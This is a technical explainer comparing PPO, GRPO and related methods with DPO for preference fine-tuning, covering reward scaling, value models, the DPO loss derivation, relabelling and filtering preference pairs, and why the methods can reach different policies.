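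Scaling rewards makes it easier to reuse a value of β with a different reward model. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), which used PPO to test reward models, standardised each score using the mean and variance of the previous thousand. Subtracting the mean does not change which policy is best, but dividing by the standard deviation does, because the KL penalty is not divided along with the scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 4, dividing by it has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by 4. The effective strength of the penalty therefore changes if the spread of scores drifts during the run. Xu and colleagues used a cruder safeguard, clipping scores at 20 to limit the effect of any single extreme score.

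A moving reference model also weakens the penalty. In the example, training to the optimum at β = 1, then training again with the result as the new reference model, gives the same optimum as β = 0.5 would have given from the start, with D at 75%. A third round corresponds to β = 1/3. The policy can therefore keep drifting from the supervised fine-tuned model for as long as training lasts. This can help when the original penalty was too strong, as it did in the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues on retraining the reward model, but it requires more trust in the reward model at each round.

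### Starting the value model

At the start of training, the value model has not yet learned to predict rewards. If it predicts 5 for the example prompt, all four advantages are negative, and PPO makes every response it samples less likely, including D. With λ = 1, the errors cancel out over many samples because PPO pushes A down harder than D. They may not cancel out in a small batch, and with a smaller λ they bias the update.

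The usual remedy is to let the value model learn first. *Probing Preference Representations* describes a run that updated only the value model for the first 30 steps. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from this warm-up in their small experiment, but used 15 iterations of it in their larger ones. They also noticed that an ordinary value model can predict impossible rewards, such as 1.4 when the maximum is 1, and that forcing its output into the possible range made training more stable. A learned reward model has no fixed range, so this fix would require clipping its scores first.

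The value model also has to keep up with a changing policy. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained their value model on a lot of data, then updated it twice for each policy update and froze its attention layers, where most of the instability arose. With one update instead of two, accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, fell from 74.8% to 69.8%. Unfreezing the attention layers barely changed accuracy on BeyondAIME (74.5%) but lowered it on the AIME 2025 competition from 97.3% to 90.6%. These models wrote long solutions with calls to a Python interpreter, and it is an open question whether a value model for ordinary chat responses of a few hundred tokens needs the same measures.

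### Which prompts to train on

PPO needs prompts but no responses or labels, so a developer can train on any prompt for which the reward model can judge responses. Ivison and colleagues note that most earlier work used either the reward model's own training prompts or a general pool of expected user requests. They found that choosing prompts that resemble the intended use improved performance on a single skill such as mathematics, but had little or no effect on average performance across all their tests. They therefore recommend targeted prompts only to developers who care about one task.

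The reward model limits how much new prompts can help, as the results of Malik and colleagues on unfamiliar prompts showed. A developer who wants a better mathematics tutor can quickly add thousands of mathematics prompts, but they help only if the reward model can distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Prompts with low reward variance also contribute little, yet take as much compute to sample as any others.

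### When to stop

The reward model's score can keep rising after quality has begun to fall, which is called overoptimisation, so it is not a guide to when training should end. A developer can save the policy at intervals and choose among the checkpoints afterwards. *Probing Preference Representations* compared checkpoints every 200 steps on validation prompts and kept the one with the best reward score. New prompts guard against a policy that has only learned its training prompts, but if the same reward model does the scoring, exposing its flaws still requires a gold judge or people.

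PPO fine-tuning has no standard run length. Xu and colleagues made five passes through their dialogue prompts with a policy learning rate of 0.00001. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) used public reward models and prompts from UltraFeedback, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy with a learning rate of 0.0000005, a twentieth of Xu's. Step counts therefore don't transfer between the two recipes.

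### Doing without the value model

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three problems with the value model: it takes up memory, it has to predict the reward of a half-written response, which is very hard, and it is least accurate early in training, when its errors can destabilise the policy. In the example, the value model was needed only to estimate that a normal score for this prompt is 1, and there are ways to do that with fewer resources.

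REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method, weights each response by its reward, usually minus some baseline. Its newer relatives differ mainly in where the baseline comes from, as *SAPO* (2026) describes. ReMax uses the score of the greedy response, the one the policy writes when it always takes the likeliest token. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, also samples a group, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

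Â_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

GRPO assigns this same advantage to every token in response i, then applies PPO's clipped objective. It usually subtracts the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss instead of building it into the reward.

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the example prompt and they turn out to be A, A, B and D.

| Response | Score | PPO with a correct value model | RLOO | GRPO |
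|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (twice) | 0 | −1 | −1.33 | −0.82 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 2.67 | 1.63 |

The three methods agree here because this group happens to average 1, like the policy as a whole. Groups of four are often less representative. About 8% of them consist of three As and a B. In those groups, RLOO gives B an advantage of 1 and GRPO gives it 1.73, even though B is an average response for this policy. Larger groups reduce the problem but require more sampling per prompt.

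Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages as large for a prompt whose scores barely differ as for one whose scores differ greatly. *Magistral* mentions earlier findings that this gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. With a learned reward model, it gives extra weight to near-ties, where the order of the scores may be noise. Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits the division, so for any fixed group size its advantages equal RLOO's up to a constant factor. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) describes REINFORCE++, which instead normalises over the whole batch and so keeps the differences between prompts.

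### What has taken PPO's place

GRPO became the dominant method for tasks with checkable answers. Hou and colleagues, writing in July 2026, call it widely used, and Qi and colleagues treat group sampling as the standard that a value model has to beat. But *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) reports that PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE are all widely used to train models that search the web. In its comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO was unstable and often collapsed, while PPO and REINFORCE converged. PPO did better on questions that take one look-up, and GRPO did better on those that take several.

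Value models came back into partial use in 2026 because an agent's attempts at a task vary greatly in length. GRPO can't use any response in a group until the slowest has finished, and by then the policy has changed. Hou and colleagues replaced groups with one attempt per task and a well-trained value model. Their method scored 29.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, against 27.0% for GRPO, and 97.3% against 93.5% on AIME 2025. Both versions used the same stricter clipping rule, which explains the stability of training more than the value model does. Without it, ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps and an existing value-model method after about 90.

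Z.ai used PPO for GLM-5.2, a large open-weights model. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, in the newsletter The Batch, earlier GLM models had learned with GRPO, but the new model's tasks ran so long that the team cut attempts into pieces and could no longer average them easily. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai kept PPO for the next version. One developer's choice is weak evidence of a general shift, but Qi and colleagues reached a similar result on other tasks. With one response per prompt, their improved value model matched or beat Dr. GRPO with sixteen, at the same total number of responses. They did not count the extra computation that the value model needs.

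Neither result is strong evidence about preference training. Hou and colleagues warn that theirs may not carry over to RLHF outside agentic tasks. *Li²SAO* (2026), which builds on their method, uses group comparisons until the value model is accurate enough, then switches to the value model. It reports that the value model helps assign credit in long chains of tool use, but adds little to single-turn reasoning beyond one baseline per response. A typical preference task is a single, fairly short turn. The closest test to training with a learned reward model is an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which another language model graded responses against a rubric. Their value-model method learned faster, but the group method eventually reached comparable performance.

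No single algorithm has replaced PPO for learned reward models. Researchers who study these models still use PPO (Malik et al., 2025) or RLOO (Razin et al., 2025; Shang et al., 2026).

### How far the comparison with DPO carries over

RLOO and GRPO share the features of PPO that matter most in a comparison with DPO. The policy learns from responses it has just generated, and a frozen reward model must score them correctly even as they change. The warnings about the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses therefore apply in full, as does the risk of overoptimisation. Neither method needs a value model, which avoids the difficulty of training one and the memory it occupies. Xu and colleagues found PPO ahead of DPO, both on original labels and on labels from a reward model, but they had tuned a version of PPO with a value model, so their result does not necessarily hold for GRPO.

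Unlike PPO, GRPO is unaffected by the scale of the scores. Multiplying or dividing all the scores for a prompt by 100 leaves its advantages unchanged. PPO made almost no progress with the compressed reward model at β = 1, but that model would train GRPO just as the true scores do, because GRPO normalizes the scores but not the KL penalty. In a group of two, the better response gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whether their scores differ by three points or a hundredth of a point. The advantages then record only which response scored higher, which is the same information a relabelled preference pair contains.

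## Relabelling a dataset and training on it with DPO

The developer makes most of the choices that shape a DPO run on relabelled pairs before training starts, when deciding which responses to compare and which comparisons to keep.

### From prompts to preference pairs

The first step is to choose prompts. As with PPO, the reward model should be able to judge responses to them. For this reason, *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) took its prompts from the reward model's own training sources. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 120,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, and kept them separate from those in its supervised fine-tuning data.

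Next, the developer either keeps the old responses or generates new ones. If the developer keeps the old ones, the reward model scores both responses in each pair, and the code swaps their labels whenever the rejected response has the higher score. To generate new ones, the supervised fine-tuned model writes several responses to each prompt. Khaki and colleagues sampled 16, each up to 512 tokens long, at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unscaled. A lower temperature makes the samples more alike. Even without lowering the temperature, two independent draws in the four-response example are identical 30% of the time, and a pair of identical responses provides no training signal.

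Scoring 16 responses ranks the two responses in each of 120 possible pairs, which is far more pairs than most developers want to train on. Sun and colleagues paired the top-scoring response with a random one, while Khaki and colleagues kept every pair whose scores differed by more than a threshold. At this stage the developer can also remove duplicates and near-ties, and check that the chosen responses are not simply the longer ones.

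The supervised fine-tuned model is then both the starting policy and the reference model for DPO training. Khaki and colleagues made four passes through their pairs with a learning rate of 0.000001 and β = 0.1. Because the responses never change, the code can compute the reference model's probabilities once, before training.

### A reward model or a language-model judge

Instead of using a trained reward model as the labeller, a developer can prompt a general language model with the question, both responses and some criteria, and ask which response is better. This method needs no preference data, and the developer can change the criteria by editing the prompt. But the model's choices aren't fitted to the human comparisons that a reward model would have been trained on.

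A judge that reads two responses together can also favour one because of its position in the prompt. Suppose the correct log-odds for response B over response A are 1, a 73% chance that B wins, but the judge adds 1.5 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. With B first, the judge prefers B with probability 0.92. With A first, that probability drops to 0.38 and the label flips. Averaging the log-odds from both orders cancels the bonus and gives 1 again. If the judge returns only a verdict, each response gets one vote, and the developer can treat the pair as a tie. Showing each pair once in a random order takes half as many judge calls and stops the bias from favouring one side across the dataset, but individual labels can still be wrong.

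Liu and colleagues used a labeller between the two kinds. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter text model on human comparisons to read two responses and output the letter of the better one. They randomly swapped the responses and their labels to remove position bias. On held-out pairs, the model agreed with the human label 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for dialogue. They scored a single response by comparing it with a baseline response from the supervised fine-tuned model and taking the log-odds of it winning. For example, a response that beats the baseline with probability 0.88 scores about 2.

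An ordinary reward model scores one response at a time, so it has no position bias and always ranks responses consistently. It also needs only 16 evaluations to order 16 responses, while a pairwise judge would need 240 to compare every pair in both orders.

Exact ties are rare with a reward model, whose scores have many decimal places, but common when a judge marks on a coarse scale. *When Data is the Algorithm* points out that GPT-4, which rated the responses in UltraFeedback, sometimes gave the chosen and rejected responses the same score, in which case the choice between them may be arbitrary. Standard DPO has no label for a tie, so the developer has to drop the pair or use a soft label of 0.5.

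An existing reward model that passed the checks on these prompts is a cheaper and more consistent labeller than a language-model judge. The judge is still useful for rechecking a sample of the reward model's labels, with each pair of responses shown in both orders.

### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the optimal policy for the shared objective:

π∗(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

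Taking logarithms, multiplying by β and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π∗(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, the score that a policy assigns to a response through its own probabilities. We can't compute the second term for a real prompt, but the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, that difference is

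r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) = β log[π∗(y_c | x)/π₀(y_c | x)] − β log[π∗(y_r | x)/π₀(y_r | x)].

The term β log Z(x) cancels because it depends only on the prompt, so both responses in a pair must answer the same prompt. In the four-response example with β = 1, log Z is 1.55, and the implicit rewards at the optimum are −1.55, −0.55, 0.45 and 1.45. Each is 1.55 below the true reward, so the differences between them equal the differences between the true rewards.

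This equation describes the optimal policy, which we don't have. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in place of π∗. The right-hand side then becomes a quantity that the code can compute for any pair, the margin m:

m = β log[π(y_c | x)/π₀(y_c | x)] − β log[π(y_r | x)/π₀(y_r | x)].

According to the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of the recorded label is σ(m). DPO makes the labels as likely as possible by minimising

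loss = −log σ(m).

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the network's score. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every log-ratio and margin is 0, and the loss for every pair is log 2, about 0.693. A first logged loss far from 0.693 often means the developer has loaded the wrong reference model.

The gradient shows what an update does:

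∇loss = −β σ(−m) [∇log π(y_c | x) − ∇log π(y_r | x)].

A step against this gradient pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor σ(−m) sets the strength of the push and equals the probability of the wrong order under the current implicit rewards. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. For a pair in the wrong order with a margin of −1, it is 0.73. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly or barely separates. The factor does not include the reward model's scores, so a pair whose scores differ by 3 points starts with the same weight as a pair whose scores differ by 0.01.

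The margin also depends on β, which makes it easy to misread. A margin of 1 means that the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1, but by a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If each response is 100 tokens long, an average change of only about 5% in the probability of each token is enough to produce the larger factor.

### What a binary label leaves out

In the example, B has a reward of 1 more than A. If many annotators compared the two, about 73% of them would pick B. Training DPO on all their verdicts is the same as minimising

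−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m), with p = 0.731.

The slope of this loss is σ(m) − p, which is zero when σ(m) = p = 0.731, at a margin of m = 1. DPO can therefore recover the size of the gap from the share of dissenting votes.

A reward model that scores B above A always labels B as the preferred response, so p = 1. The slope of the loss is then σ(m) − 1, which is negative at every margin m, so DPO can always lower the loss by increasing the margin.

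| Margin | Loss, label always B | Loss, soft label 0.731 | Odds of B to A at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.582 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.855 | 15.1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.352 | 111 |

If the reward model labels all six pairs in the example this way, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy approaches one that always answers D. This happens at any β, even though the optimal policy under the shared objective at β = 1 answers D only 43% of the time. Relabelling with an accurate reward model removes the annotators' mistakes, along with the information those mistakes carried about how close the responses were. Relabelling a typical human dataset removes less information than this example suggests, because each pair has a single label and the policy can only learn the size of a gap by generalising across similar pairs.

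Real runs don't reach infinite margins, because developers use small learning rates and stop after a few passes over the data. But the length of training then helps determine how far the model moves from the reference model, which β was supposed to control, so two runs with the same β can end at very different distances from it.

A soft label avoids the problem. The code can use σ(gap) as p, because the reward model learned its scores by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula. Drawing the label at random with that probability has the same effect on average.

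Soft labels make DPO depend on the scale of the scores, as PPO does. The compressed reward model, whose scores were a hundredth of the true ones, gives B over A a soft label of 0.5025, so DPO would stop at a margin of 0.01. Before using soft labels, a developer should check on held-out pairs that responses with a label near 0.73 win about 73% of the time, and rescale the scores if they don't.

### Training on the size of the gap

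Another remedy is reward distillation, which Fisch and colleagues proposed in 2024. It uses no labels and trains the margin to match the reward gap by minimising the squared difference between them. For B and A, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1, as it is with the soft label.

Sun and colleagues treat this and several other methods as cases of one reward-aware loss, an idea that NVIDIA first used in 2024 for its Nemotron-4 340B model:

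loss = D[ β log(π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)) ‖ η(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) ].

D measures the distance between the policy's margin and the reward model's gap, and η rescales the scores. If D is half the squared difference, the result is reward distillation. If D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses with probabilities σ(η × gap) and σ(m), the gradient is the same as with a soft label. Ordinary DPO is the KL version with an infinite gap. IPO, another variant of DPO, is the squared version with a target of ½ for every pair. This fixed target stops the margin from growing but doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

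The table gives the slope of each loss at the start of training, with η = 1, and the margin at which the slope becomes zero. A more negative slope pushes the pair apart more strongly.

| Loss | Slope, B against A (gap 1) | Slope, D against A (gap 3) | Margins where training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard label | −0.50 | −0.50 | none |
| IPO | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Reward-aware, KL | −0.23 | −0.45 | 1 and 3 |
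| Reward-aware, squared | −1.00 | −3.00 | 1 and 3 |

The slope of the KL loss stays between −1 and 1, but the slope of the squared loss grows with the gap, so a single response that the reward model overrates by 20 points can dominate a batch. If the reward model orders a pair correctly but exaggerates the gap, for instance because one response is longer, both losses also train the policy towards the exaggerated gap, whereas hard-label DPO is unaffected.

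The KL version extends to more than two responses, and the normalising term still cancels. The code applies a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities that sum to one, to the implicit rewards to get predicted probabilities and to the reward model's scores to get targets. It then pushes each response up or down by the difference between the two. In the example, the implicit rewards all start at 0, so each response has a predicted probability of 0.25. The scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 give targets of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. The first update pushes D up strongly, leaves C nearly unchanged and pushes A and B down.

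So far, these losses have stronger support from theory than from experiments. On a fixed dataset, Sun and colleagues found that the KL version performed about as well as ordinary DPO and the squared version performed worse.

### Sampling pairs from an estimate of the optimum

The choice of responses made a much larger difference in an early study by Liu and colleagues (2023), who argued that DPO should ideally train on pairs drawn from π∗, the policy it tries to estimate. Nobody can sample from π∗ directly, so they approximated it with rejection sampling.

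For each prompt, Liu and colleagues sampled 64 candidates from the supervised fine-tuned model and scored them. Their code went through the candidates, accepting each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score among those not yet accepted, and repeated this until it had eight. With a very large β it accepts every candidate it considers, so the eight are ordinary samples from the model. As β approaches zero it accepts only the top scorers, which some other papers call "rejection sampling". On the summarisation task they tried β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and 0.5 gave the best win rate as measured by the labelling model.

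The method can only choose among responses that the starting model writes. A response with a probability of 0.1, like D, almost always appears in 64 draws, but one with a probability of 0.001 appears for only 6% of prompts, however high its reward.

Liu and colleagues matched the eight accepted responses into four pairs, labelled the pairs and trained on them with the DPO loss. In the derivation of DPO, the same β appears in the optimum and in the loss. They set the two separately and got their best result with 0.05 in the loss, a tenth of the value used for sampling. The mismatch makes some sense because, with hard labels, the β in the loss no longer determines where training ends.

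They compared these pairs with the original ones and with fresh samples from the supervised fine-tuned model. An AI judge, PaLM 2-L with a few worked examples in its prompt, compared the trained policies' responses with the datasets' reference answers. Human raters picked the best of the three policies' responses and rated each from 1 to 5. The dialogue data came from Anthropic and the summaries were of Reddit posts.

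| Pairs for DPO | Dialogue: AI judge | Dialogue: raters' pick | Dialogue: rating | Summaries: AI judge | Summaries: raters' pick | Summaries: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 24.0% | 15% | 3.04 | 67.7% | 21% | 3.84 |
| Fresh samples | 39.6% | 22% | 3.21 | 69.0% | 10% | 3.74 |
| Rejection-sampled | 41.0% | 31% | 3.37 | 71.9% | 48% | 4.02 |

On dialogue, sampling and labelling new responses produced most of the gain in win rate, as measured by the AI judge, and rejection sampling added 1.4 points. The gain from rejection sampling was larger when measured by the raters.

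On summaries, the labelling model, the gold judge and the AI judge all scored the fresh-sample policy above the one trained on the original labels, but the raters chose the fresh-sample policy half as often as the other. Vote-splitting may explain part of this disagreement. If the two policies trained on new samples wrote similar summaries and the rejection-sampled one was usually slightly better, it would take most of the other's votes. But vote-splitting can't explain why the fresh-sample policy also had a lower average rating. Agreement among three automatic scores is therefore weak evidence of an improvement when two of them come from models trained on the same human data.

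A simpler alternative to rejection sampling was to use all 64 fresh samples in a knockout tournament, in which the winner of each pair goes on to another comparison. This reached a 71.1% win rate with the AI judge on summaries, 0.8 points below the rejection-sampled pairs. A gap of this size means little, because the paper gives both 69.0% and 68.5% for what appears to be the same fresh-sample policy. A tournament among the eight rejection-sampled responses raised the win rate with the labelling model by a point but didn't improve it with the AI judge.

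The rejected responses mattered. Fine-tuning on only the best-scoring sample for each prompt reached 25.0% on dialogue, about the same as DPO on the original labels.

With an 11-billion-parameter policy instead of the 770-million-parameter one, the AI judge's win rates on dialogue were 52.8%, 66.8% and 70.3%, in the same order as the table. On summaries they were 85.0%, 85.7% and 86.0%. The original pairs already worked well there, so new pairs barely helped.

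Later work kept the sampling and labelling of new responses more often than the rejection step, with mixed results. In a 2024 test by Frick and colleagues, DPO on fresh samples failed to improve the policy with four of nine reward models. In 2025, Sun and colleagues reported clear gains when the same model labelled the data and acted as judge.

### Choosing pairs by the reward gap

A developer can set a minimum reward gap to filter out near-ties, whose labels are the least reliable. Soft labels have a similar effect without a threshold, because a near-tie gets a label close to 0.5 and hardly moves the policy.

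In RS-DPO, Khaki and colleagues pass the score gap between two responses through the logistic function and keep the pair if the result exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 corresponds to a gap of 1.73, which would keep A–C, B–D and A–D in the four-response example. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 2.20 and would keep only A–D. Unlike best-against-worst selection, this method takes several pairs from a prompt whose scores vary a lot and none from a prompt whose scores are all similar.

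They tested it in 2024 on Llama-2-7B with 10,300 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. GPT-4 graded the responses on MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of ten, and AlpacaEval, which counts wins against an older OpenAI model.

| Training | Pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| DPO, original labels | 10,300 | 5.26 | 65.3% |
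| DPO, best against random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0% |
| DPO, best against worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| DPO, gap above 2.20 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |
| DPO, gap above 1.73 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| DPO, gap above 1.39 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |
| PPO, same reward model | – | 5.22 | 69.2% |

All the DPO runs on new samples beat the original labels on AlpacaEval, though best-against-random selection did worse on MT-Bench. The best threshold is much less clear. Lowering it to 1.39 helped on AlpacaEval here, but cut the win rate from 74.9% to 67.6% on a second set of prompts, from the question-answering dataset WebGPT. These figures are also noisy. Changing the temperature in the gap formula instead of the threshold produced almost the same cut-off and 63,796 pairs, but the policy scored 77.3% instead of 79.7%.

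This is one of the few studies to use the same reward model for both methods, and DPO on relabelled samples outperformed PPO. However, the PPO run used 8-bit versions of the policy and the reward model to fit into memory, and the paper reports only one KL weight, 0.2. The result shows what a small team with eight 40-gigabyte GPUs might get, but it is weak evidence about well-tuned PPO.

In *Mixed Preference Optimization*, Gou and Nguyen (2024) examined near-ties in Anthropic's dialogue data. More than half of the pairs had scores less than 1 apart, and their reward model agreed with the human labels on these pairs much less often than on the rest. They also argue that such pairs would train a policy badly even with correct labels. If the two responses are nearly the same text, making one more likely and the other less likely changes many of the same token probabilities in opposite directions,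 so the updates largely cancel.

They sampled two new responses for each of about 80,000 prompts and split the pairs by whether their scores differed by more than 2. DPO on the 20,000 "easy" pairs, which had the larger gaps, reached an average reward of 1.907, compared with 1.859 on all the pairs. The difference is small, and the reward model that labelled the pairs also computed these averages. The safer conclusion is that the other three-quarters of the pairs added nothing, so dropping them saves training time.

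Gou and Nguyen ran DPO on the easy pairs, then PPO on the 60,000 hard prompts. PPO doesn't require response pairs because the policy generates its own responses during training. For this second stage, the DPO-trained policy replaced the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference model. The two-stage method reached a reward of 2.80, compared with 2.51 for PPO alone on all the prompts.

The new reference model explains much of that result. When the supervised fine-tuned model remained the reference in the PPO stage, the reward was only 1.92, lower than for PPO alone. Moving the reference weakens the KL penalty, which tends to raise the training reward whether or not quality improves. Human raters did prefer the two-stage policy to PPO on 50 helpfulness prompts, where it won 62% of comparisons and lost 19%. On 50 harmlessness prompts, 78% of comparisons were ties.

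### Rechecking the labels of existing datasets

A reward model can also check pairs that already have labels. In 2025 *When Data is the Algorithm* did this for five open DPO datasets, using a reward model built on Llama-3-8B. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the model's scores contradicted the stored label on 20–30% of the pairs. A second reward model gave similar results. Contradictions were less common in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, where each rejected program is a copy of the chosen one with bugs deliberately inserted.

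When a reward model contradicts a human label, either could be wrong. The labelling model of Liu and colleagues disagreed with 27–30% of held-out human labels on its own tasks, so a rate of 20–30% is about what an ordinary reward model would produce on ordinary data. If annotators in the four-response example judged each of the six pairs once and followed the Bradley-Terry formula, even a reward model with the true scores would contradict 18% of their labels on average. Reversing all the labels that model contradicted would correct them, but a reward model biased towards long answers would also reverse some correct labels.

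To build UltraMix, the researchers dropped the contradicted pairs instead of reversing them. They kept only pairs whose chosen response scored fairly high and whose prompt was rated good or excellent, and not very easy, by a language-model judge. They also removed duplicates. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy averaged 50.1 across 14 benchmarks before DPO, 54.0 after DPO on TuluDPO, and 54.2 after DPO on UltraMix.

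Most of the gain came from restoring pairs to the dataset. The filters had removed too many information-seeking and reasoning prompts, and the policy had become slightly worse at following instructions. Adding 17,000 mathematics and code pairs whose labels agreed with the reward model's scores raised the average to 55.4. Adding another 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs, chosen with less strict requirements for the prompt, raised it to 56.0. The final mixture also beat TuluDPO on all seven other models in the study. A filter based mainly on large reward gaps gave the Llama policy an average of 54.0, no better than unfiltered TuluDPO.

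UltraMix keeps the original labels, so its success is better evidence for using a reward model to select pairs than for using one to relabel them. Separating the effects of selection and relabelling would take three DPO runs on the same prompts: one with the stored labels, one with the labels reversed where the reward model contradicts them, and one with those pairs removed.

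## Why the two methods can produce different models

PPO and DPO have the same target, the optimal policy π∗ for a reward model's scores. Both are guaranteed to reach it if four conditions hold. The policy network must have enough capacity to represent π∗. The labels must follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so that B beats A in 73% of comparisons rather than all of them. The dataset must cover every response that matters. Training must continue until neither method can improve its own objective.

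### When both methods reach the same optimum

Under all four conditions, DPO and PPO reach the same policy, π∗. The DPO loss for a pair is lowest when the margin equals the reward gap. If the dataset pairs A with B, B with C and C with D, those three margins fix the ratios between all four probabilities. The probabilities must sum to one, so only π∗ fits. PPO also reaches π∗ because the shared objective has no other maximum.

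When a reward model labels the data, the developer can choose whether the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Soft labels follow it by construction if they equal σ(gap), where the gap is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses. Hard labels that always pick the higher-scoring response break it, which lets DPO overshoot that gap.

Human labels can violate it too, but this doesn't necessarily make the two methods produce different models. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. If the pairs are equally common, the best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score, and neither PPO nor DPO changes their relative probabilities. More generally, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions,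 and training is exact, then fitting a reward model and optimising against it gives the same solutions as fitting the policy directly, however few pairs there are. If the objective includes a reference model, the proof also requires that the policy can represent the optimum.

### Responses missing from the data

Suppose the dataset contains only the pair A and B, with the correct soft label of 0.731. The DPO loss is lowest when the odds of B to A are 2.04, and C and D don't appear in it at all. Each of these policies reaches the minimum loss of 0.582:

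| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The optimum, π∗ | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 2.08 |
| C and D keep their reference probabilities | 0.230 | 0.470 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.17 |
| C and D disappear | 0.329 | 0.671 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

The network determines which of them DPO finds. If every response had its own parameter, training would lower A's and raise B's, and end close to the second row. In a language model the responses share parameters, so training on A and B also moves C and D, in a direction that the data don't determine. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out that this can help when A and B are both mediocre, because a network that generalises well may shift probability to D without being trained on it.

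PPO gets direct information about responses C and D. The starting policy writes one of them in three out of ten attempts, the reward model scores it, and PPO updates the policy based on that score. Relabelling the pair A and B gives DPO no comparable information about C and D, though sampling new responses can.

PPO also has to sample a response before it can learn from it. Suppose there is a fifth response, E, with a reference probability of 0.0001 and a reward of 10. At β = 1 the optimal policy generates E 32% of the time, but a policy near the reference model generates it about once in 10,000 attempts. PPO can approach rare responses gradually. It reinforces somewhat better responses, and the updated policy then generates ones that the starting model almost never did. A dataset sampled only from the starting model would contain almost none of these.

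*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* gave a more extreme example in 2024. The reference model writes y₁ half the time and y₂ the other half, and never writes y₃. The dataset has one pair, in which y₁ is preferred to y₂. If the policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which falls to zero whenever b does. A policy that writes y₁ 10% of the time and y₃ the other 90% therefore minimises the DPO loss. PPO can't produce this policy, because π∗ gives no probability to a response that the reference model never writes. Xu and colleagues conclude that the policies PPO can find are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

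Song and colleagues object that the example needs a preference that is certain, which implies an infinite reward gap. But a soft label would only fix the ratio between the probabilities of y₁ and y₂, and y₃ could still take any share of the total probability. Song and colleagues prove that a DPO-trained policy can have infinite KL divergence from the reference model even when rewards are bounded.

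The example depends more on the reference model giving y₃ zero probability than on the hard label. Real language models give every response some probability. If y₃ had a reference probability of 0.001, a reward model that scored y₂ very low and y₃ about 8.4 points above y₁ would fit the single pair almost perfectly and, at β = 1, would lead PPO to nearly the same bad policy. So PPO is safe only if its particular reward model scores y₃ sensibly, or if the KL penalty is strong enough to outweigh y₃'s reward once the policy starts writing it. DPO uses neither safeguard for responses outside its dataset.

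Xu and colleagues saw this in a small experiment with eight prompts, eight possible responses and a dataset that covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also scored some unseen responses too highly, but PPO kept them rare.

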